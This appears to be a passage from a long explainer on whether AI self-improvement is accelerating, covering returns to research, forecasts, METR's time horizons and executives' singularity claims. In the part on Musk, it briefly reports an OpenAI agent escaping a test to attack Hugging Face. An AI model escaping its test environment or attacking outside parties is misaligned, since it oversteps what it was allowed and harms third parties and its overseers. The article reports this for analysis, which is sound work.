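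The finding might also mean that methods need more computing before they help at all. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training computing multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training computing, whichever is smaller. If computing stays at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also point out that the finding could have an innocent explanation, because companies expected to have more chips every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number.

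A leading model can take months to train, so a loop that needs a new model at each step can't run in days. Forethought answers that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. A 30-fold gain, for example, could let a company train a model ten times bigger in a third of the time. Training time would then delay the acceleration rather than prevent it, if such gains kept coming.

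A direct experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Older objections to runaway self-improvement

People doubted runaway self-improvement long before anyone tried to measure r, and several of their arguments don't depend on computing power.

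Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near* in 2011. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases and new theories they need to explain it, so progress slows as understanding deepens. Allen and Greaves thought human-level software would require this understanding of the brain, and that faster hardware couldn't supply it.

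Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only part of that describes the brain. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

Neither side anticipated how AI would progress. Much as Allen and Greaves expected, neuroscientists still can't explain how the brain thinks, but language models became useful without an explanation. Kurzweil's genome argument, like the DNA argument against Hippke, doesn't show how to find the design. Kurzweil's planning problem used linear programming, where Epoch AI's estimate of r is 1.1, so even his best example of software progress would only just sustain a feedback loop.

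In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six reasons for doubt:

- Speeding up a dog's brain would not teach the dog to play chess, so faster hardware doesn't make a machine smarter. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on Moore's law alone. The software loop relies on better methods, and speed does help a system that can already do research.
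- Human intelligence is not a special point that machines must accelerate away from once they pass it. That is true, but the loop requires only that machines can do AI research.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this and for its opposite, a system that is excellent at improving algorithms but mediocre elsewhere.
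- Returns may diminish. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, a machine can improve for ever without becoming twice as intelligent. This is possible, and r is an attempt to measure whether it is so.
- Intelligence may have fundamental limits. It surely does, but nobody has shown that they lie close to human level.
- Some problems take so much computation that even exponential improvement barely helps. People live with such problems by finding approximate answers, and a machine could do the same.

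Walsh's argument about diminishing returns is the most damaging of the six, and the philosopher David Thorstad later supported it with better evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He cited the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad thinks AI research will probably follow the same pattern, so a claim of sustained acceleration needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

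Ideas for better chips have clearly become harder to find, but the same figures imply a high r. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. That makes r about 5, though this is probably too high because chip designers also had better tools and more money each year. At that value, if chips could have designed their successors and done nothing else, progress would have accelerated despite the harder problems. Thorstad's evidence shows that each improvement is not as easy as the last, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

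Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in ability at tasks such as chess. Whether a gain looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure ability, since intelligence has no natural unit. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the choice of scale cancels out, and what matters is how much extra research a better system gets done.

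Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2008 to what he called "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argued that a superintelligence couldn't find a cure for ageing just by reading everything written so far. Somebody would have to run trials on cells, animals and people, and those would take years because bodies age slowly, however fast the machine thinks.

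Kelly is right about medicine, and probably about most of science. Even in the GPT-2 contest, where a full trial takes minutes, the leading contributors told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. But software tests run as fast as computers allow, so for AI research his objection becomes the argument about computing power. If AI self-improvement accelerates, AI systems could become far better at improving algorithms while new drugs still had to wait for trials. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy.

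### How much AI research does AI do?

By 2026 the companies had begun to publish measurements, most of which outsiders can't check. The most direct was Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research at that level went from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

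Anthropic used its own Claude agents to make the ratings. One read internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research activities, another looked into how people had done them, and a third gave the scores (Vlădescu, 2026, *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report). A bias in how Claude rates its own importance would affect every score.

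The index also measures who did the work, not how much the work mattered. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an orchard robot that picks the low fruit. People still have to pick the high fruit, so the robot can fill a good share of the baskets without shortening the harvest. METR tested this on the GPT-2 contest by letting six AI models work from an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. People had needed about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, so the full 33-fold gain would represent roughly 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work.

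Other measures show AI doing more in research:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of published studies on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.
- Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
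- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents went from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

More spending and activity do not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at the company. His estimate assumes the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

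As Claude wrote more code, human review became the next bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. If writing code is half of a job and becomes instantaneous, the whole job gets only twice as fast. An internal Anthropic study from October found that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

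### Has AI made AI research faster?

Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR (2026), an outside group, had judged that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

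METR then made its own estimate, with access to Anthropic's staff, computing records and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of tests. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. On that basis, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, consistent with Anthropic's statement that the effect was less than a doubling. Employees' guesses in informal polls went as high as twelvefold.

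This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to work, but it has unusual limits. To protect its trade secrets, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. METR also found that researchers mainly used the models as assistants, and that AI working alone had so far contributed little progress.

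A faster pace is not necessarily a self-sustaining one. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They test for it by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research, r, which they put at 1.
2. The extra research effort that results when a model scores one point higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.
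3. The number of points that models gain from more efficient methods, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.

The product has to exceed 1, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%. In other words, when methods become three times as efficient, the resulting models must triple the amount of research done.

The best available data fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that gave engineers little clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so tripling efficiency would not quite double the research effort. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and if it were really twofold, that would be about 4% per point.

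The threshold depends on uncertain estimates. With the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and everything else unchanged, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The engineers' 9% would then be enough to sustain an acceleration, but a twofold gain would still not be. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect per point to keep growing. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that limits on data, computing power or experiments could each cause an acceleration to die out, but that the evidence for any of these is not strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

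None of these companies has run the loop on a fixed supply of electricity. METR found that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but that finding does not show what would happen if the growth stopped. To find out how much of the 1.9-fold pace would remain, a company would have to stop adding chips while its researchers kept working, and no company has a commercial reason to do that.

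## When do forecasters expect a singularity, and has one begun?

People have predicted dates for superhuman machines since the 1960s, and some, such as Good's guess of before 2000, have passed. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would exist before 2010. He was right about the hardware, since he estimated the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations a second and an American supercomputer, Roadrunner, passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. But his forecast failed because nobody knew how to write a program that could use that speed to think, not for lack of electricity. In 1998 he had already moved human-level AI to 2040 and intelligence far beyond it to 2050.

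Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast period has a few years left. In four informal polls that Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billion times by merging with machines. He calls this merger the singularity. He gave both dates in 2005 and repeated them in 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

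He worked out the 2045 date from computing power:

1. All living human brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that does as many.
3. People will spend about $1 trillion a year on computers, which buys a billion of them.

The computers bought in one year would then do 10³⁵ calculations a second. If each calculation is a 16-bit operation, this would take about 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts on conventional chips at the energy-efficiency limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated. That is roughly 2,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil expected reversible computing, which is still experimental, to reduce the energy needed. The energy argument is therefore a strong objection to his 2045 date but a weak one to the 2029 date, which requires only a machine that matches one person.

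The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that a singularity was compatible with physics and might even happen if humans survived long enough. But he thought that progress in transport and energy had slowed, and that more ordinary problems would come first. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Aaronson reacted to a run of mathematical proofs by AI systems in November 2026 with the same two-word expletive, written four times in capitals. He was clearly impressed, but his reaction didn't include a new date for a singularity.

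### The forecasts in late 2026

Four groups publish often-cited forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Its figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports the group's latest update.

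| Source | Event | Date | Condition | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 | Same | Same survey |
| FRI, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 |
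| FRI, superforecasters | Same | Median 2047 | Same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well on school maths and language puzzles, and learns a video game | August 2028 | None | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well in exams and programming | October 2032 | None | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 |
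| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | By 2027 | None | The group's own staff, November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | None | Same |

All of these dates are for AGI, or something close to it, which would normally come before a singularity.

In a survey published in 2017, researchers assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technical progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey took place long before AI systems wrote most of the code at any AI company, and opinion may have shifted a good deal since.

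### Why the dates differ by decades

The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when they would be able to do every occupation, and the forecast for occupations was 69 years later. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers may find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than replacing a surgeon, or they may not have thought about it much.

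FRI's condition makes its dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050. Multiplying the two gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date by which the experts think AGI more likely than not is later than that. (This is approximate, since the two medians come from separate questions.)

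The definitions differ too. A system could pass Metaculus's weaker test but fail FRI's because of a single non-physical occupation it can't do. Metaculus's stronger test includes assembling a model car, which an AI with superhuman ability in AI research might not be able to do.

Some of the forecasts are also old. AI Impacts' date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 respondents hadn't seen any of the coding agents companies use now. FRI itself says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

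The AI Futures Project relies more on trends, so its forecasts change quickly. It chose 2027 for its original scenario, then moved the date later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as proof that the scenario had been fiction, and said that even its co-creator Daniel Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. Within a year or so, the group had returned to 2027. The Business Times reports that in November the group moved its forecast five months earlier, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. That estimate is real evidence, but it covers one company and is quite uncertain, so the forecast could easily move later again.

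Power supply plays almost no part in most of these forecasts. Respondents to the surveys and on Metaculus give a date, and each decides what to assume about chips and electricity, if anything. The AI Futures Project's model includes growth in computing power, so an electricity shortage would affect its forecast indirectly, by limiting how many chips companies can run. Krauss started from energy and got 120 years, but he was estimating when a computer will match the brain while running on ten watts.

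The omission matters less for the early dates than for the late ones. Even on the IEA's projections, data centres will keep growing through 2027 and 2028. If AGI takes until 2050, its arrival could easily depend on how much power and how many chips the world can add before then.

### METR's time horizon

Many of the shorter forecasts lean on one measurement. METR wanted to express what AI can do in units that mean something outside a test, so it uses the time that people need:

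1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds, which falls as tasks get longer.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If b is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of h.

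A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail half its attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model itself might finish in 20 minutes.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

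METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Other estimates since then have put the doubling time at about four months.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. Models will reach a 50% success rate on year-long software tasks by the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in early 2030 if each takes 196 days.

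Nobody can tell which rate holds now, because the test has too few hard tasks. A fitted curve estimates h well when the model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. If the model passes nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its estimated position depends on a handful of results. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, since someone has to spend weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

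METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought a horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2026 was plausible, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Her guess was reasonable, since extending the trend from February gives about 80 hours if the horizon doubles every four months and about 155 if it doubles every 89 days. The significance of a 100-hour horizon is much less clear, because the tasks have definite answers that a computer can check, while research often consists of deciding what is worth trying. The horizon also leaves out cost, so a model that used a hundred times as much electricity would get the same score.

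### The claims that it has already begun

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies went from predicting a singularity to saying that one had begun. Altman said on a podcast in July that "we are now in the singularity, this is the moment", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He said that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed it at lunch, but not very seriously. He also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

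Altman means something close to Kurzweil's accelerating change. In his 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was past the "event horizon", but he described only a "larval version" of machines improving themselves. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* points out that Altman explicitly distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without people. Altman also expected AI systems to produce new insights by 2026, which looks right given that year's mathematical results, and robots to do physical tasks in the real world by 2027.

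His exponential curve creates a difficulty, because an exponential has no special point at which things take off. Waiting s years just multiplies the curve by a constant:

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt)

An exponential curve has the same shape from every point on it, flat behind and steep ahead. Someone on the curve in 1926 or 1976 would also have felt that the great change was happening then. Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in 2006 about one of Kurzweil's charts, which measures time backwards from the present and so shows a singularity "now" whatever year one draws it.

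Elon Musk declared in January that the singularity had begun, and did so again on 22 July. His July post replied to a list of recent events, given in 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, that included several results on old mathematical problems, the discovery of many unknown software flaws, and the escape of an OpenAI agent from a test to attack the AI company Hugging Face. A week later he wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That is true, but computers have been superhuman at chess since the 1990s, and Musk did not say how many such abilities would amount to a singularity.

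Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May he said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and Shivam reports that he described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him more fully as saying he thinks people will realise in ten years that this is where they were standing. He is predicting what people will see in hindsight, so he could be right even if nothing decisive has happened yet.

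Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, used the term in an economic sense when they dated the beginning of the singularity to 1 January 2026 in an August letter to investors. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that they called the term vague and possibly overused, but had seen long-term trends shift, including a sharp rise in the number of new firms. Stripe sees such a rise early because new online businesses need a way to take payments. It also profits from them, and the Collisons reported that first-half revenue had grown 41% in a year.

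Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most definite statement. In a lecture on 17 October during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, he said that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he reasons that better AI helps researchers make discoveries, which improve technology and infrastructure, which in turn make better AI possible. This resembles Good's loop, except that people still take part in it and it involves all of science.

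Clark doesn't think AI systems are fully improving themselves yet. In May he put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. In the autumn he moved his best guess for full self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). One reason was a test called TasteVal, which compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI development. The best model beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test covers designing and interpreting experiments, but not choosing which problem to work on, which is arguably the hardest part.

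By late November the case for a singularity rested largely on mathematical results. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It also lists rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, which Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart. These would be extraordinary achievements, but a proof about prime numbers doesn't make the next model more capable, so even many such proofs don't show that AI has begun to improve itself at a rising rate.

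By Good's definition, the singularity has not arrived. AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August but ran none of it alone. Across the industry, according to Axios, people still choose the goals, check the results and run the computers. The singularity may well have begun in Altman's or the Collisons' sense, which requires much less.

### What the sceptics say

Marcus said that Altman was copying Musk and that none of these executives had defined "singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He is mostly right about the missing definition. Clark described a mechanism and the Collisons named a statistic, but none of them said what would prove them wrong.

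Jensen Huang of Nvidia called talk of a singularity speculative and "made up", although he had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two positions are consistent if AGI means AI that does human work well and a singularity means a point beyond which people can't predict what will happen.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney dispute the idea that machines are catching up with people. They say there is "no single ladder" of intelligence for both to climb. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can do, and people imagine a mind behind its words because it talks like a person. They see the attack on Hugging Face as a security failure at OpenAI, not a sign of superintelligence. This seems a fair account of the attack but a weaker argument against a singularity, since a system that couldn't tie a shoelace might still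 be able to design a better successor.

Robert Szczerba, a technology executive, accepts that AI is advancing unusually fast but finds no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Bostrom, who stands between the two camps, sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but says that today's systems, though brilliant, can't go on learning as they work. He also doubts that anyone would notice the moment of no return, just as an astronaut falling into a large black hole would feel nothing on crossing the horizon, beyond which there is no way back.

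### Economic tests

Economic statistics might show a singularity coming even if nobody would notice the moment itself. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this in his 2015 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He reasoned that a singularity strong enough to transform the world must also transform the national accounts, and would leave signs there well in advance.

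The most important sign is capital's share of income, meaning the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software and not to workers. A simple growth equation shows why it matters. Suppose that the number of workers stays the same, that technology improves by a rate a each year, and that capital grows as fast as output. If capital's share is α, output grows at

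g = a / (1 − α)

When a is 1%, growth depends on α like this:

| Capital's share of income | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 100% |

Machines can make more machines but not more workers, so the supply of workers limits growth as long as production needs plenty of labour. As capital's share of income approaches 100%, that limit disappears and growth accelerates without bound.

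Whether the share rises depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and the economy's other inputs. When σ is above 1, firms replace other inputs with computing as it gets cheaper, and computing takes a growing share of total spending. When σ is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth depends on work computers can't do, such as nursing or laying bricks.

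Only two of Nordhaus's tests came out positive. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital. An approaching singularity should also make productivity and wages grow faster, but this was not happening. He estimated that at recent rates, even the two positive indicators would take around a century to reach the level of a singularity.

The American figures have moved a little in his direction since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of business income fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Labour's share was around 63% in 2000, so capital's share has risen by about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would take about another 85 years to reach 80%. Spending on AI data centres must also have raised information technology's share of capital. But productivity has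 grown by only about 2% a year since 2019, close to its average since the 1940s, and a falling labour share means that pay is growing more slowly than output per hour.

Robert Gordon, another American economist, argues from the longer record that progress is not accelerating. Measured growth slowed around 1970 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, although computers became millions of times faster in between. This is a strong argument against Kurzweil's assumption that faster computing brings faster progress in general, but a weaker one against future acceleration, because a new technology can be well under way before its effects appear in the statistics. Factory owners, for example, took decades to reorganise production around electric motors.

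Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology, counts milestones instead. In a 2021 article he looked for breakthroughs as important as the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure or the Internet. On the exponential trend that believers in a singularity propose, there should have been five in the previous 20 years, and he found none. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken an S-curve for an exponential. The equation for an S-curve is

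y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and y is almost exactly L·e^(k(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. Growth is at its fastest at m, and afterwards it slows. Early data can't distinguish the two curves, so a good exponential fit is no evidence that a ceiling is far away.

Which events count as milestones is a matter of opinion. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber warned that people remember recent events differently from distant ones, which could make history seem to accelerate when it doesn't. The same bias could work against Modis, since few people in 1960 would have ranked the transistor beside nuclear energy. His article also appeared before ChatGPT, which he might now have to count as a milestone.

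Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the Industrial Revolution made it a further 60 times faster. If AI brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

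The executives' own figures are much lower than that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* mentions Musk's speculation that growth could reach triple digits in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the economy would at least double every year. Clark described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Spread over four years, that increase is 9.4% a year, or a doubling every eight years. Clark admitted that the scenario "sounds very outlandish" and said it assumes that the technology keeps improving, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

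Even that would be far faster than the American economy normally grows. At a steady pace, it would add about $2.9 trillion to American output in the first year, roughly twice what a normal year adds before adjusting for inflation. Unless most of the growth comes at the end, the 2027 figures should start to show whether the scenario is happening.
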